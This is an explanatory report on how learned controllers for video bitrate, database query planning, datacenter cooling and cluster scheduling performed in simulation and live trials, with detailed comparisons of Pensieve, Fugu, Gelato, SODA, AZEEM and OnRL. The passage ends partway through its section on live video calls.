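# Learned controllers in production networks, databases and datacenters: what operators reported

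## What is a learned controller, and what counts as production?

A learned controller is a component of a computing system whose decisions, or the predictions behind them, come from a model fitted to data. It replaces a baseline, which is a rule or algorithm that engineers wrote by hand. Since about 2016, companies have tried learned controllers for streaming video, running database queries, cooling datacenters and assigning work to machines. The field has no settled vocabulary, but Maas (2025) offers a usable start in *Has Machine Learning for Systems Reached an Inflection Point?*, a keynote from Google DeepMind. There, a "system policy" describes how a component makes decisions about running programs, and a learning-based system uses machine learning to implement one. That definition doesn't cover cooling plants, which run no programs, but they raise the same engineering problem.

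### The control loop in a video player

Every controller in this report works in a loop. It observes something and makes a decision, and the outcome changes what it observes next. A video player is a small example.

A streaming service cuts each video into chunks of a few seconds and encodes every chunk at several bitrates. The bitrate is the number of bits used for each second of video, and a higher bitrate gives a better picture but a larger file. The player downloads chunks into a buffer, and playback removes one second of video from the buffer every second. Before each download, an adaptive bitrate algorithm picks which version to fetch. In *Neural Adaptive Video Streaming with Pensieve*, Mao, Netravali and Alizadeh (2017) used a test video with chunks of about 4 seconds and six bitrates, from 300 to 4,300 kilobits per second.

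Suppose the buffer holds 6 seconds of video, the last chunk was encoded at 1,200 kilobits per second, and the connection delivers 2 megabits per second. A 4-second chunk at the top bitrate contains 17.2 megabits and takes 8.6 seconds to arrive, so the buffer empties and the video freezes for 2.6 seconds. A 4-second chunk at 1,200 kilobits per second arrives in 2.4 seconds and leaves 7.6 seconds of video in the buffer.

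An engineer needs a single number to compare such outcomes. The simplest score that Mao and colleagues use takes the chunk's bitrate in megabits per second, subtracts 4.3 for every second of freezing, and subtracts the size of any change in bitrate from the previous chunk. The top bitrate in the example scores 4.3 − 11.2 − 3.1, or about −10. Staying at 1,200 kbps scores 1.2. A different weight on freezing would favour different choices, so setting the weights means deciding what viewers care about.

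A common baseline chooses the bitrate from the buffer level alone. The version that Mao and colleagues tested aims to keep at least 5 seconds of video in the buffer and picks the highest bitrate once the buffer holds more than 15 seconds. Any algorithm, learned or not, has to account for how a greedy choice now can force several poor ones later. In *Practical Machine Learning for Sequential Decision Problems on the Internet*, Yan (2020) argues that sequential decision problems are distinguished by this need to plan ahead, because each decision may change the controller's later inputs.

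### What the controllers decide

A bitrate algorithm chooses a video quality for each viewer every few seconds. A bad choice causes a blurry picture or a freeze, and viewers leave if either happens often enough.

A query optimizer turns each database query into a plan that specifies which operations to run, in what order, and across how many machines. *Deploying a Steered Query Optimizer in Production at Microsoft* (Zhang, Interlandi and colleagues, 2022) reports that the optimizer in SCOPE, an internal data-processing system at Microsoft, does this for hundreds of thousands of jobs a day. Two plans that return the same answer can differ in running time by orders of magnitude, so one bad plan can waste a great deal of machine time and delay the result.

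A database uses an index to find where a record is stored, given its key. With a B-tree, the standard index, the database searches down a tree of sorted keys. With a learned index, it uses a model to predict the record's position and then searches nearby. A poor prediction only makes that search longer, but a slow model delays every lookup, and there are often many thousands of lookups a second.

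A cooling plant controller chooses which chillers, pumps and fans to run and sets their setpoints, which are target values, such as the temperature of the chilled water, that simpler equipment then maintains. It must cool the servers enough to protect them without wasting electricity. *Controlling Commercial Cooling Systems Using Reinforcement Learning* (2022) explains that most plants follow a hand-written rulebook called the Sequence of Operations. *Safety-first AI for autonomous data centre cooling and industrial control* (Gamble and Gao, 2018) describes Google's learned system, which reads thousands of sensors and acts every five minutes.

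A cluster scheduler decides which physical machine will host a new job or virtual machine (a rented slice of a server that behaves like a whole one). According to Maas, each cluster at Google has hundreds to more than ten thousand hosts and receives 10 to 100 requests a second. Bad placements leave spare capacity in pieces too small to use, or put two demanding jobs on the same host, which slows both. Moving a running virtual machine to fix a bad placement can interrupt the customer.

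### Where the model sits

In the most direct design, the model makes the decision. Pensieve, by Mao and colleagues, uses a neural network that takes in recent download speeds, the buffer level and the sizes of the next video chunk, and outputs the bitrate. The model's mistakes reach the viewer unless the engineers add a guardrail, a check outside the model that blocks, limits or reverses its decisions.

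Other teams use the model only to predict and leave the decision to a classical algorithm. In Fugu, the bitrate system in Yan's dissertation, a neural network estimates how long each version of a chunk would take to arrive, and a conventional planner chooses which version to send. The prediction is easy to check because the chunk arrives a few seconds later. Maas recommends this split in general, provided the algorithm can tolerate prediction errors. In his example, a model predicts how long each piece of data will be needed, and a memory allocator packs together data with similar predicted lifetimes and adapts when a prediction is wrong.

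The split also gives engineers an obvious place for a fallback, meaning a return of control to the baseline. *SOL* (Wang, Berger and colleagues, 2022) describes a framework for management software on cloud servers in which the model and the part that acts run in separate loops. If the model fails an accuracy check, the acting part receives a cautious default prediction instead of the model's. If no fresh prediction arrives in time, the acting part should take a safe action.

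Google's cooling system also belongs here, although it has been described as direct AI control. Its networks forecast how possible actions would affect energy use and temperatures, and the system then picks the combination with the lowest forecast energy use that satisfies the safety constraints. "Direct" means that the system carries out the actions itself, whereas operators had earlier carried out its recommendations by hand.

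A model can also propose changes that take effect only after a test. QO-Advisor, the Microsoft system that Zhang and colleagues describe, suggests changing a single optimizer rule for a given job, and if the change passes the tests, it applies the next time the job runs. This is probably the safest arrangement, but it needs time for testing, which a video player with six seconds of video left doesn't have. It also needs the same case to recur, as more than 60% of jobs in SCOPE do.

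### How the models learn

Supervised learning trains a model to predict a recorded outcome from recorded inputs. Fugu's predictor learns this way from every completed download, using the chunk's size and the state of the connection to predict how long the download took. The method suits prediction because the log contains the right answers, but it suits decisions less well because the log records only the results of the old controller's choices, not what would have happened under the alternatives.

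Reinforcement learning trains a policy, a mapping from observations to actions, by trial and error. At each step the learner observes a state, takes an action and receives a reward, which is a number such as the video score above. Training makes actions that led to higher total reward more likely. The goal is to maximise the expected sum of γᵗ·rₜ, where rₜ is the reward t steps ahead and γ is a discount slightly below 1. Pensieve uses γ = 0.99, so a reward 100 chunks away counts for about 37% of an immediate one. Because later rewards count, a policy can learn to accept lower picture quality now to build up the buffer.

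A controller that learns by trial and error makes mistakes, and few operators want those mistakes to affect their customers. Pensieve therefore learned in a simulator, which could run through 100 hours of video downloads in ten minutes. Rawat (2026), in *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics*, calls the researcher's usual position "simulator omnipotence", meaning that whoever owns the simulator can try anything, millions of times, at almost no cost. A controller that learns on a live machine does not have this freedom. Wang and colleagues built an experimental agent that decides when to run processors above their normal speed. It picks a random speed 10% of the time so that it keeps learning, and bad picks affect the customer's workload.

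A contextual bandit is a learning algorithm that picks one option per case and receives feedback only on that option, so it must keep trying some options that look inferior. For a database query, the context is the information available about the job, the options are the available changes to its plan, and the reward is the improvement from the chosen change. Unlike full reinforcement learning, a contextual bandit treats each case as separate and does not plan for how one choice affects the next. This is reasonable for unrelated database jobs but would be a poor fit for consecutive chunks of one video.

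### The four deployment stages

"Deployed" covers too much to be useful, so each system needs a label for how far it got.

"Simulation" here means that the controller's decisions never reached live traffic. It includes tests on simulators, recorded data and laboratory testbeds, and reruns of real jobs on separate machines. It also includes shadow mode, in which the new controller logs what it would have done while the old one stays in control.

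In a trial on live traffic, the controller's decisions affect real users or machines, but only some of them or only for a limited period. The trial may be a canary (a small first release that engineers watch closely) or an A/B test, which randomly assigns live users, sessions or machines to the old or the new controller. Random assignment keeps other differences, such as a quieter week on the network, from being mistaken for an effect of the controller.

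A learned controller is on by default if it handles the ordinary case within some stated scope unless someone switches it off. It is withdrawn if the operator removed it after live use. An operator may withdraw a controller because it failed, because a better one replaced it, or because priorities changed.

*Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) recommends a similar path for new controllers: offline tests, simulator stress tests, replay, shadow mode, a limited canary, and full deployment only after engineers have tested monitoring and rollback. Many systems stop at the early stages. *From PID to Reinforcement Learning in Building HVAC Control* (2026) cites an earlier review in which only 11% of studies of reinforcement learning for building control had reached a real building. For datacenters, *Artificial Intelligence for Energy Optimization in Data Centers* (2026) finds that evidence from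 deployments has lagged behind the algorithms, and warns that simplified assumptions about load inflate simulated performance.

"Evaluated on a production workload" does not mean "runs in production", though the two are easy to confuse. The QO-Advisor paper reports both. Zhang and colleagues reran real jobs from a production workload in a pre-production environment. They call these paired reruns A/B tests, but no live traffic was involved and no customer depended on the output. Based on the results, Microsoft turned the system on by default for that workload in November 2021. The experiments still belong to the simulation stage and cannot show how the system behaved once it was switched on.

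An operator's name on a paper does not show that the system ran in production. SOL came partly from Microsoft, and its paper surveys the 77 management agents on the company's Azure servers. But according to the paper, the production agents of the time did not learn on the machines they managed. The three learning agents in the paper were the researchers' own experiments.

### Regressions, the tail and distribution shift

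A regression is a case that runs worse under the new controller than under the baseline. (The statistical method of the same name is unrelated.) Averages can easily hide regressions. For example, 100 database jobs that each take 60 seconds have a total running time of 6,000 seconds. If a new optimizer cuts 99 of them to 54 seconds but slows the last to ten minutes, the total still falls slightly, to 5,946 seconds, even though one job now takes ten times as long.

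For that reason, operators watch the tail, the worst few percent of cases, such as the slowest 1% of requests. They usually express it as a percentile. The 99th percentile is the value that 99% of cases fall at or below. One of the agents in SOL lends out idle processor cores, and its guardrail monitors the 99th percentile of the time that customers' virtual processors wait for a real one. When that figure gets too high, the agent returns all the cores.

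An apparent regression can also be noise. Engineers estimate the noise with an A/A test, which runs the same configuration against itself. When Zhang and colleagues ran SCOPE jobs ten times each with nothing changed, more than 90% of the jobs exceeded the 5% variation in running time that product teams typically expect. A single before-and-after comparison of one such job is therefore weak evidence of a change's effect.

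Distribution shift is a difference between the data a model was trained on and the data it receives in use. It can happen because conditions change, as weather, equipment and load all do at a cooling plant over the years. It can also happen when only the measurements change. Wang and colleagues point out that the data a server reports can change meaning between processor designs or operating systems, and that a model will often keep learning and predicting from it anyway.

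A simulator can build in a shift from the start by leaving out an effect that real networks can have. In video streaming, the internet's standard transport protocol may start sending slowly again after a pause between downloads, and a small chunk can finish before the connection regains full speed. Mao and colleagues saw this on an emulated link with a fixed capacity of 6 megabits per second, where low-bitrate chunks had lower download speeds. The controller's choice of bitrate therefore affected the speeds it measured. Their simulator assumed no such effect, which is correct only if the video server has the slow restart turned off.

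Retraining on fresh data is the usual remedy for drift, but it is hard to know how much it helps without a comparison. *On Sample Selection for Continual Learning* (2024) describes one on Puffer, the research site where Yan's group streamed live television to the public. The site retrained Fugu's predictor every day on samples from the previous two weeks, and also ran a copy last trained in February 2019. If the network had drifted in a way that mattered, the frozen copy should have performed worse than the retrained one.

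## Did learned bitrate selection beat simple rules for real viewers?

The frozen copy of Fugu did about as well as the retrained one. On the same website, during most of 2019, a neural network trained by reinforcement learning failed to beat a simple rule based only on the buffer. Later learned controllers did beat that rule on the site, one of them by a wide margin. But when another group tried the best ones on viewers around the world in 2025, video stalled more with them than with the rule. Facebook and Amazon have tested learned systems on far more viewers and found average gains of at most a few percent.

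### Buffer rules, planners and Pensieve

Buffer rules differ in how they use the buffer level to choose a version of the next chunk. BBA uses it to cap the chunk's size. BOLA-BASIC, which Puffer has also hosted, scores each version using its picture quality, its size, the buffer level and two tuning constants. It fetches the version with the highest score, or waits if the buffer is too full.

Model predictive control (MPC) first estimates the network's speed, usually as the harmonic mean of the last five measurements. A single slow download lowers this mean more than it lowers an ordinary average. If four downloads ran at 4 megabits per second and one at 1, the harmonic mean is 2.5 and the ordinary average is 3.4. The controller then predicts how the buffer would change under different sequences of versions for the next five to eight chunks. It sends the first chunk of the sequence with the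 best total score, then plans again. RobustMPC is a more cautious variant that lowers its speed estimate when its recent estimates have been wrong.

Pensieve uses one neural network in place of the forecast and the plan that engineers had written by hand. In 2017 its designers reported gains of 12–25% over earlier algorithms, mostly on recorded network traces, with some short tests on real connections. Pensieve was still at the simulation stage, with no evidence from ordinary viewers.

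### The Puffer trial

*Learning in situ* (Yan, Ayers and colleagues, 2020) reports a trial of bitrate controllers on Puffer, a Stanford streaming service that carried six television channels in 2019. The researchers found viewers through online advertisements and press coverage, and paid some people to watch. Puffer's server encodes each two-second chunk of video in ten versions, from about 200 to 5,500 kilobits per second. The server also chooses the bitrate, which commercial services usually leave to the viewer's device, so the researchers can switch controllers without changing anything in viewers' browsers. It assigns each session to a controller at random, and viewers don't know which one they have. The trial used live traffic, but a university ran it rather than a commercial operator.

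The primary analysis covers 637,189 streams, or 13.1 years of video, from January to October 2019. "Time stalled" is the share of viewing time when the picture was frozen. Picture quality is measured by structural similarity (SSIM), which is how closely the compressed picture matches the original, on a decibel scale where higher is better.

| Controller | Learned part | Time stalled | Picture quality | Variation in quality | Mean time on site |
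|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fugu | Prediction | 0.13% | 16.64 dB | 0.74 dB | 33.6 min |
| MPC | None | 0.22% | 16.61 dB | 0.79 dB | 30.8 min |
| BBA | None | 0.19% | 16.56 dB | 1.11 dB | 32.1 min |
| Pensieve | Whole decision | 0.17% | 16.26 dB | 1.05 dB | 31.6 min |
| RobustMPC | None | 0.12% | 16.01 dB | 0.98 dB | 31.0 min |

Pensieve stalled about a tenth less than BBA, a difference smaller than the margin of error on either figure, and its picture quality was 0.3 decibels lower. RobustMPC had the fewest stalls but the worst picture quality. Fugu was the only controller that beat BBA on both measures.

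These results depend on a small minority of viewers, because only 4% of the streams ever stalled. Connections slower than 6 megabits per second accounted for 14% of viewing time but 83% of the stalls, so a controller that handles good connections perfectly can still rank last.

Viewers with Fugu also stayed 5–9% longer on average. The whole difference came from the longest 4% of sessions, those over three hours, and Yan and colleagues write that they do not fully understand it. The ranges for Fugu (33.6 ± 0.9 minutes) and BBA (32.1 ± 0.8 minutes) overlap slightly, so this is weaker evidence than the figures for stalls and quality.

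The Stanford team used Pensieve's released code, asked its designers for advice, trained six models and picked the best after trying them on a few real networks. The comparison may still have been unfair, because Pensieve was trained to favor a high bitrate, while the other four controllers chose using the SSIM of each available version. Pensieve might have done better if it had been trained for picture quality. But that difference can't fully explain its results, because BBA also delivered a higher average bitrate.

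### A different ranking in the emulator

Yan and colleagues then rebuilt the kind of laboratory test in which Pensieve had originally won. They ran the Puffer server locally and connected automated browsers to it through a network emulator, which added a 40-millisecond delay and limited capacity to match recordings of American home broadband. Twelve browsers played the same ten-minute clip repeatedly, across more than 15 hours of these recordings.

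In the emulator, Pensieve stalled least and MPC had the best picture quality. Nearly all the controllers fell along a curve where fewer stalls meant lower quality. That pattern did not hold on live traffic, where MPC stalled more than any other controller and BBA matched or beat both MPC and Pensieve.

To test how much the training environment matters, the team trained a copy of Fugu in the emulator and put it on the live site in early 2019. It did far worse than every other controller, including the Fugu trained on live data. Both copies had the same design, so the difference must come from the training environment.

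For a month in early 2020, the team ran a version of Pensieve trained on traces from actual Puffer sessions. The experiment split 244,028 streams among four controllers. The new version did better than the original Pensieve but significantly worse than BBA and Fugu. Training on representative recordings was apparently not enough. The simulator still left out how a controller's choices affect the speeds it measures, and earlier controllers' choices also bias the recordings.

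Pensieve could in principle learn from live viewers instead of a simulator, but noise makes this hard. Reinforcement learning changes a policy slightly and checks whether the reward changes, and the team calculated that it takes about two years of video to distinguish two controllers whose true performance differs by 15%.

### How Fugu works

Fugu keeps the MPC planner and replaces its speed estimate with a neural network. Before each chunk, the network receives the sizes and download times of the last eight chunks and the size of a version the server might send. It also receives statistics that the server's operating system keeps about the connection, such as the round-trip time and packets in flight. These statistics exist as soon as the viewer connects, so Fugu can start a new session at a higher quality than a controller that must wait for its first downloads.

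The network outputs probabilities for how long the proposed chunk will take to download, not a speed. It divides the possible times into 21 ranges: the first is under 0.25 seconds, the second is 0.25 to 0.75 seconds, and the last is anything over 9.75 seconds. The chunk's size is an input because download speed can depend on it. The network is small, with two hidden layers of 64 units, and takes less than 0.3 milliseconds per chunk. Fugu has five such networks, one for each of the next five chunks.

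The planner scores each option much as Pensieve's reward does, but it uses picture quality instead of bitrate and subtracts 100 for each second of stalling. It weights each possible download time by its probability and finds the plan for the next five chunks (about ten seconds) with the highest expected total score. It then sends the first chunk and plans again.

The probabilities matter because a planner that uses only the most likely download time can miss the risk of a stall. Suppose the buffer holds 3 seconds of video, and a high-quality chunk has a 95% chance of arriving in 1 second and a 5% chance of taking 5 seconds. That planner predicts no stall and sends the chunk, while one that uses both outcomes includes a 5% chance of a 2-second stall. At 100 decibels per second of stalling, the expected penalty is 0.05 × 2 × 100, or 10 decibels. The high-quality chunk rarely improves the picture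 by that much, so the second planner sends a smaller one.

The team removed these features one at a time. Fugu spent five times as much time stalled when it used a single best guess instead of probabilities, with no significant gain in quality. That result comes from only 39 days of video, so the effect is large but its exact size is uncertain. When a linear model replaced the neural network, Fugu stalled 2.5 times as much, over 448 days of video. In offline tests, a version that ignored chunk size when predicting speed was much less accurate. Fugu's lead therefore depended on details of the predictor, and a plainer learned predictor would have lost to BBA.

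The team could find no benefit from daily retraining, which took the server about six hours each time and gave more weight to recent days. Over 490,596 streams, they compared the retrained model with copies last trained in February, March, April and May 2019. Some copies were up to 11 months old by the end, and the team called daily retraining "overkill". They did not conclude that a frozen model is safe forever, since a new kind of connection could still cause trouble before the next retraining.

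Fugu never left the trial stage, but the trial grew. Yan counts 120,000 users and 60 years of video on Puffer by June 2020.

### Facebook trains a network and ships a formula

While Puffer was collecting its data, Facebook tested ABRL, a descendant of Pensieve, on its own website. *Real-world Video Adaptation with Reinforcement Learning* (Mao, Chen and colleagues, 2019) compares ABRL with Facebook's existing hand-written controller, which its engineers had tuned over time.

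The team trained ABRL in a simulator on more than 100,000 traces from Facebook's own viewers, and had to change the standard method. Facebook's videos come in different sets of bitrates, so the same network runs once for each version of a video and scores it. Traces also differ so much that a good reward may only mean a fast connection, so the team replayed each trace several times and compared each run with the average for that trace. This raised the final reward by about 12%.

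The third problem was defining the reward. Facebook wanted higher quality without more stalls, and no fixed set of reward weights expresses that goal. So it searched over different sets of weights, training a controller with each, and looked for the highest quality among the controllers that kept stalls within a limit relative to the existing controller.

Then the engineers threw the network away. When they plotted its decisions, they saw that the boundaries between one bitrate and the next were nearly straight lines. They sampled many combinations of predicted bandwidth and buffer level, recorded the average bitrate that the network favoured for each, and fitted a linear formula to the results:

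intended bitrate = a × predicted bandwidth + b × buffer level + c

The player computes this number and picks the highest available bitrate below it. For example, with made-up constants of a = 0.5, b = 0.1 and c = −0.2, a predicted bandwidth of 3 megabits per second and a buffer of 10 seconds give 2.3 megabits per second. If the video is available at 1, 2 and 4 megabits per second, the player fetches the 2-megabit version.

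Engineers could read and check the formula, and it was easy to ship inside the web player, but it performed worse than the network in simulation. Its stall rate was 0.8% worse on average and 8.9% worse at the 95th percentile, and picture quality was 0.6% lower. The difference was mainly in the sessions with the most stalling, where a good controller matters most.

Mao and colleagues also tried training the three constants directly by reinforcement learning, without the network, but the result was worse than the heuristic Facebook already had. They suspect that the training method has trouble finding a good policy when the model is so simple, even if one exists. The large network was useful for finding the formula. They concede that for a rule this simple, an automated search over its constants is currently more practical than reinforcement learning.

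Facebook compared the formula with its existing controller in a week-long worldwide A/B test on more than 30 million sessions. Average bitrate rose by 1.6%, stalls fell by 0.4% and watch time rose by 0.2%. On connections slower than 500 kilobits per second, bitrate rose by 5.9% and stalls fell by 2.4%. The test covered only the website, where most viewers have good connections, and the team expected more room for improvement on mobile phones. ABRL is documented as a trial on live traffic, in which a linear rule with constants from a learned model set the bitrate.

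### How much data does a 0.4% change need?

The gain in bitrate was statistically significant on every day of the test, with a 99% confidence interval above zero. Mao and colleagues claim only that the formula matched or beat the old controller on stalls each day. Yan and colleagues read the same study as finding no change in stalls beyond statistical noise.

A rough calculation supports the sceptical reading. On Puffer, with at least 2.5 years of video per controller, the margin of error on a stall ratio was 13% to 21% of the ratio itself. If the margin shrinks with the square root of the amount of data, as it does for ordinary averages, narrowing it from 13% to 0.4% would take about 1,056 times as much data (13/0.4 = 32.5, squared). Puffer had about 127,000 streams per controller, so each controller would need around 135 million, while Facebook had just over 30 million sessions in total.

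This comparison is rough. Facebook's data may have been less noisy than Puffer's, because Facebook's viewers had steadier connections and the company measured stalls differently. But a few very long stalls can dominate a total, and the margin of error then shrinks more slowly than the square-root rule predicts. Even if the margin were exactly 0.4%, a 0.4% change would be barely detectable.

The same arithmetic casts doubt on much of the earlier literature, which reported gains of 3–25% from simulations or from live tests that lasted hours or days. In a conference talk, Yan (2020) said that a precision of 20% requires two years of video per controller. On the first day of the Puffer experiment, about 600 people watched a total of 17 days of video, which by the square-root rule is too little to rank five controllers.

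### Reinforcement learning returns to Puffer

Puffer's early results suggested that engineers should use learning for prediction and leave the decision to a classical planner. A later entrant, Gelato, made that advice look less certain. *Plume* (Patel, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) describes Gelato as a controller that, like Pensieve, learns the whole decision by reinforcement learning in a simulator.

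They concluded that the training data contained too many easy cases. In two months of Puffer traces from 2021, fewer than 6.5% had an average speed below the bitrate of the highest-quality video. A learner that draws traces at random therefore trains almost entirely on connections where the best choice is obvious. Plume, their training method, computes statistical features of each trace, groups similar traces into clusters, and draws from rare clusters more often. The simple version that went live weights each trace by the inverse of its cluster's share of the data, so the learner sees a cluster with 5% of the traces as often as one with 95%.

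Gelato also differs from Pensieve in that it optimizes for SSIM instead of bitrate, receives the size and quality of every version of the next five chunks, and keeps a record of recent stalls.

The team ran two versions of Gelato on Puffer from October 2022 to October 2023, under code names that recur in later papers. "Maguro" was trained with Plume, and "Unagi" was trained on randomly drawn traces. Maguro spent 81% less time stalled than BBA and 78% less than the February 2019 copy of Fugu, and its picture quality was 0.15 and 0.12 decibels higher, respectively. It also stalled 75% less than CausalSim, a buffer rule that other researchers had tuned with an improved simulator. The comparison covered 58.9 years of video across all controllers. Patel, Zhang and colleagues give the period as eight months rather than a year in *Practically High Performant Neural Adaptive Video Streaming*, the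 slides for a talk on the same work, and add that the team never retrained the controller.

Effects this large are far outside Puffer's noise. The new sampling explains only part of the gain, because Unagi alone stalled 45% less than CausalSim. Going from Unagi to Maguro removed slightly more than half of the remaining stalls. The rest of the gain must come from Gelato's design, its goal or its training data. The data can't be the whole explanation, because the version of Pensieve trained on Puffer traces in 2020 still lost to BBA. Like Fugu, Gelato reached a trial on live traffic.

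### The same controllers outside the United States

Maguro learned from the same Puffer audience it later served. Hoffman, Dietmüller and colleagues (2025) asked in *Into the Wild* how it would perform for other viewers. They object that Puffer has only one server, at Stanford, and only US viewers. They also suspect survivorship bias, in which viewers with poor streams give up and drop out of the data. As evidence, they cite the frozen copy of Fugu, whose stall ratio fell by roughly half between February 2019 and February 2025 although the model had not changed. Faster home connections could also explain the trend, but either way Puffer's traffic has become easier to serve.

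From February to June 2025, the ABR-Arena platform streamed video from servers in Zurich, Ohio, São Paulo and Mumbai to 11,156 paid participants in 93 countries. Because they were paid to watch, the participants were less likely to leave when the picture was bad.

In March 2025, Maguro and Unagi still beat Fugu on Puffer, and BBA came last. The ranking reversed on ABR-Arena, where Maguro's stall ratio was 277% higher than Fugu's and Unagi's was 265% higher. In São Paulo, Maguro and Unagi both spent more than 3% of the time stalled. BBA matched Fugu on stalls, with somewhat worse picture quality. Fugu itself stalled 86% more in São Paulo than in Ohio.

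This is good evidence that a controller's lead on Puffer may not carry over to other places, but the exact figures are uncertain. The experiment collected 510 hours of video, about three weeks, for four controllers in four places, and only 20 hours came from Mumbai. Yan's rule of thumb was two years of video per controller, although stalls were much more common here than on Puffer, so each hour carried more information. Sessions averaged less than three minutes, which probably gives extra weight to the start of a stream, when the buffer is empty and the risk of a stall is highest. Hoffman and colleagues call their results preliminary and note that cloud servers may not resemble the networks of a large streaming company.

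The pattern does fit the difference in design. If Fugu's predictor is somewhat wrong in a new place, its planner still accounts for the buffer level and the penalty for a stall, while Maguro and Unagi rely only on the policies they learned from Puffer's traces.

### Amazon's controller without learning, and a learned tuner

Amazon Prime Video instead chose a controller with no learned component. *SODA* (Chen, Lin and colleagues, 2024), a paper from three universities and Amazon, describes it and gives practical reasons for avoiding learned ones. A controller like Pensieve works best when it has trained for a particular set of bitrates, chunk lengths and network conditions, and a large service has too many combinations to keep up with. Engineers also can't shift the balance between quality and stalls without retraining the model.

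SODA chooses bitrates to minimise a combined penalty for low picture quality, distance of the buffer from a target level, and changes in bitrate. It has no separate penalty for stalls. A penalty on stalls alone would stay at zero while the buffer held even a fraction of a second of video, whereas SODA's penalty grows steadily as the buffer drops below its target. To run on cheap devices, SODA considers only plans in which the bitrate moves in one direction, which cuts the computation about a hundredfold. It estimates download speed with a simple average over recent downloads.

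Amazon compared SODA with its tuned production controller in an A/B test on live broadcasts. The test ran for more than a week in over ten countries and included more than 50,000 hours of SODA sessions. On set-top boxes, SODA changed the bitrate 88.8% less often and people watched 5.9% longer. In web browsers, it reduced time spent stalled by up to 53%. The paper's evidence comes from a trial on live traffic, although the paper calls this a production deployment.

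Those gains are much larger than Facebook's, but the two companies started from different baselines. Nobody has published a live comparison of SODA with a learned controller. Chen and colleagues compared SODA with Fugu in an emulator on 1,000 slow Puffer traces, and SODA's overall score was 30% higher. That result may not hold for real viewers, because Puffer's own emulator rankings didn't match its live results.

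The newest operator account, *Predict, Prune, Play* (Sharma, Hamadanian and colleagues, 2026), also comes from Prime Video. It presents AZEEM, which uses a learned model to recommend a playback configuration for each type of device instead of choosing bitrates directly. A configuration includes which bitrate algorithm to run, how to tune it, and how many chunks to download at once. The best choice varies a great deal. When players downloaded three chunks at once instead of one, one device stalled in 0.5% fewer sessions and another in 11.4% more. Of 84 configurations, 64 were the best for at least one combination of device, network type and video quality.

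For a new device, AZEEM first tries three configurations that between them suit most existing devices. A small neural network, trained on data from a randomised experiment with more than 50 device types, then predicts how the other configurations would perform, and AZEEM tries the most promising ones. This produces a shortlist of about five configurations, and a separate system shifts live traffic toward whichever is performing best.

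The shortlist is a response to distribution shift, which was a problem here even though Puffer's retraining test had found no sign of it. The best configuration in January was often no longer the best in February. When the researchers made each tuning method select a single configuration, more exploration led to worse selections for nearly all the methods, because they had fitted patterns that soon disappeared.

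In a two-week trial, AZEEM controlled 10% of the traffic for 300 combinations of device, network and video quality. A combined score for stalls, picture quality, stability and startup delay improved by 2.2% on average (the paper's abstract gives 2.7%), and it rose in more than 70% of the combinations. Much of the gain was in startup delay, which a bitrate rule only partly controls. *AZEEM*, the slides for a conference talk by Sharma, Hamadanian and colleagues (2026), describes the baseline as a service that runs bandit algorithms over configurations that engineers had picked by hand, so the trial did not compare AZEEM with a simple rule.

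## How did learned bitrate control do in live video calls?

Learned controllers have helped most on poor or changing networks, and one of Alibaba's controllers made sessions on steady networks worse. Alibaba, Microsoft and Meta have tested them on their own users, in trials ranging from 151 people to 101 million sessions. The companies gave their models different amounts of control, because a bad decision in a live call affects the viewer in under a second.

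### Why calls leave so little room for error

A player of recorded video can buffer 60 to 200 seconds, according to lecture notes from UC Santa Barbara. A live call can't buffer ahead like this because the video doesn't exist until the camera captures it, and even a one-second buffer would make conversation awkward. The sender also has to set a bitrate for video it hasn't encoded yet, whereas the players in the previous section had the size of every chunk in advance.

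Suppose a link carries 1 megabit per second and a round trip takes 70 milliseconds. If the controller estimates 1.5 megabits per second, the excess data queues in the network, and every second of sending adds half a second of delay. Taobao Live, Alibaba's live shopping service, counts a stall whenever the round trip exceeds 300 milliseconds, a limit this session would pass after 0.46 seconds. An underestimate does less harm because it only makes the picture blurrier than necessary.

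Meng, Zhuang and colleagues point out in *MAE* that when bandwidth drops, the video encoder can be slow to reduce its output. This lag causes delay spikes that a better bandwidth estimator alone would not prevent.

### Google Congestion Control

Learned bitrate controllers are usually compared with Google Congestion Control (GCC), which comes with WebRTC, the open-source software behind many calling apps. *From Ember to Blaze* (2023) describes GCC's core as a combination of two signals, packet loss and changes in delay.

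GCC gets its delay signal by comparing the gaps between packets. If two packets leave 20 milliseconds apart and arrive 25 milliseconds apart, the later one took 5 milliseconds longer to arrive. A run of such differences means a queue is growing, so GCC cuts the bitrate. When the queue is gone, it raises the bitrate again to look for spare capacity. A separate rule raises the bitrate when less than 2% of packets are lost, holds it between 2% and 10%, and cuts it above 10%. GCC then uses the lower of the two bitrates.

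The loss rule works badly when packets are lost for reasons other than congestion, such as a weak radio signal. Sending less data doesn't fix the signal, so the viewer gets a worse picture without any benefit.

### OnRL: learning during live sessions

In *OnRL*, Zhang, Zhou and colleagues (2020) describe a controller that learned by trial and error from people using Taobao Live. They distrusted simulators. When they moved two simulator-trained models to a laboratory testbed and replayed the same network recordings, video stalled 65% and 51% more than in the simulator.

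About every 50 milliseconds, OnRL's neural network takes in recent packet loss, throughput, delay and changes in delay, and picks one of 25 bitrates between 0.1 and 2.5 megabits per second. The reward rises with throughput and falls with loss, delay and abrupt changes. The training method limits how much each update can change the policy. Phones at the time could not train the network, so it ran on Alibaba's servers, usually about 10 milliseconds away.

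Each user had a copy of the model that kept learning during the session. Once a day, a server averaged the copies' parameters, a technique known as federated learning. New users started with the plain average, but for a returning user the server could give extra weight to that user's own copy. In a test with eight models and three network recordings, the best weight for the user's own model was 0.4, with the other seven sharing the remaining 0.6. Video stalled 0.27% of the time with that mixture, compared with 2.25% with the plain average and 4.09% with the user's own model. Three recordings are too few to settle the best weight, but the gap suggests that other users' experience was useful.

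Live video also made it hard for OnRL to learn from its decisions, because the app didn't always send at the rate OnRL chose. A sudden scene change produces a burst of data, and a still scene produces too little. So the team gave OnRL the gap between the chosen and actual rates as an input, and halved the weight of a decision's reward when the gap was large. On the testbed, this cut the stall rate from 2.56% to 1.14%.

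### How OnRL switched to the rule

OnRL treated a rising trend in delay as abnormal. It computed a weighted sum of the same packet-gap differences that GCC uses, with weights of 1/2 for the most recent, 1/4 for the one before it, then 1/8, and so on. If the last three differences were 8, 4 and 4 milliseconds, starting with the most recent, the sum would be 4 + 1 + 0.5, or 5.5. GCC took over when the sum exceeded a threshold, and the learned controller resumed when the trend ended. The threshold adapted to recent conditions, since no fixed value would suit every network.

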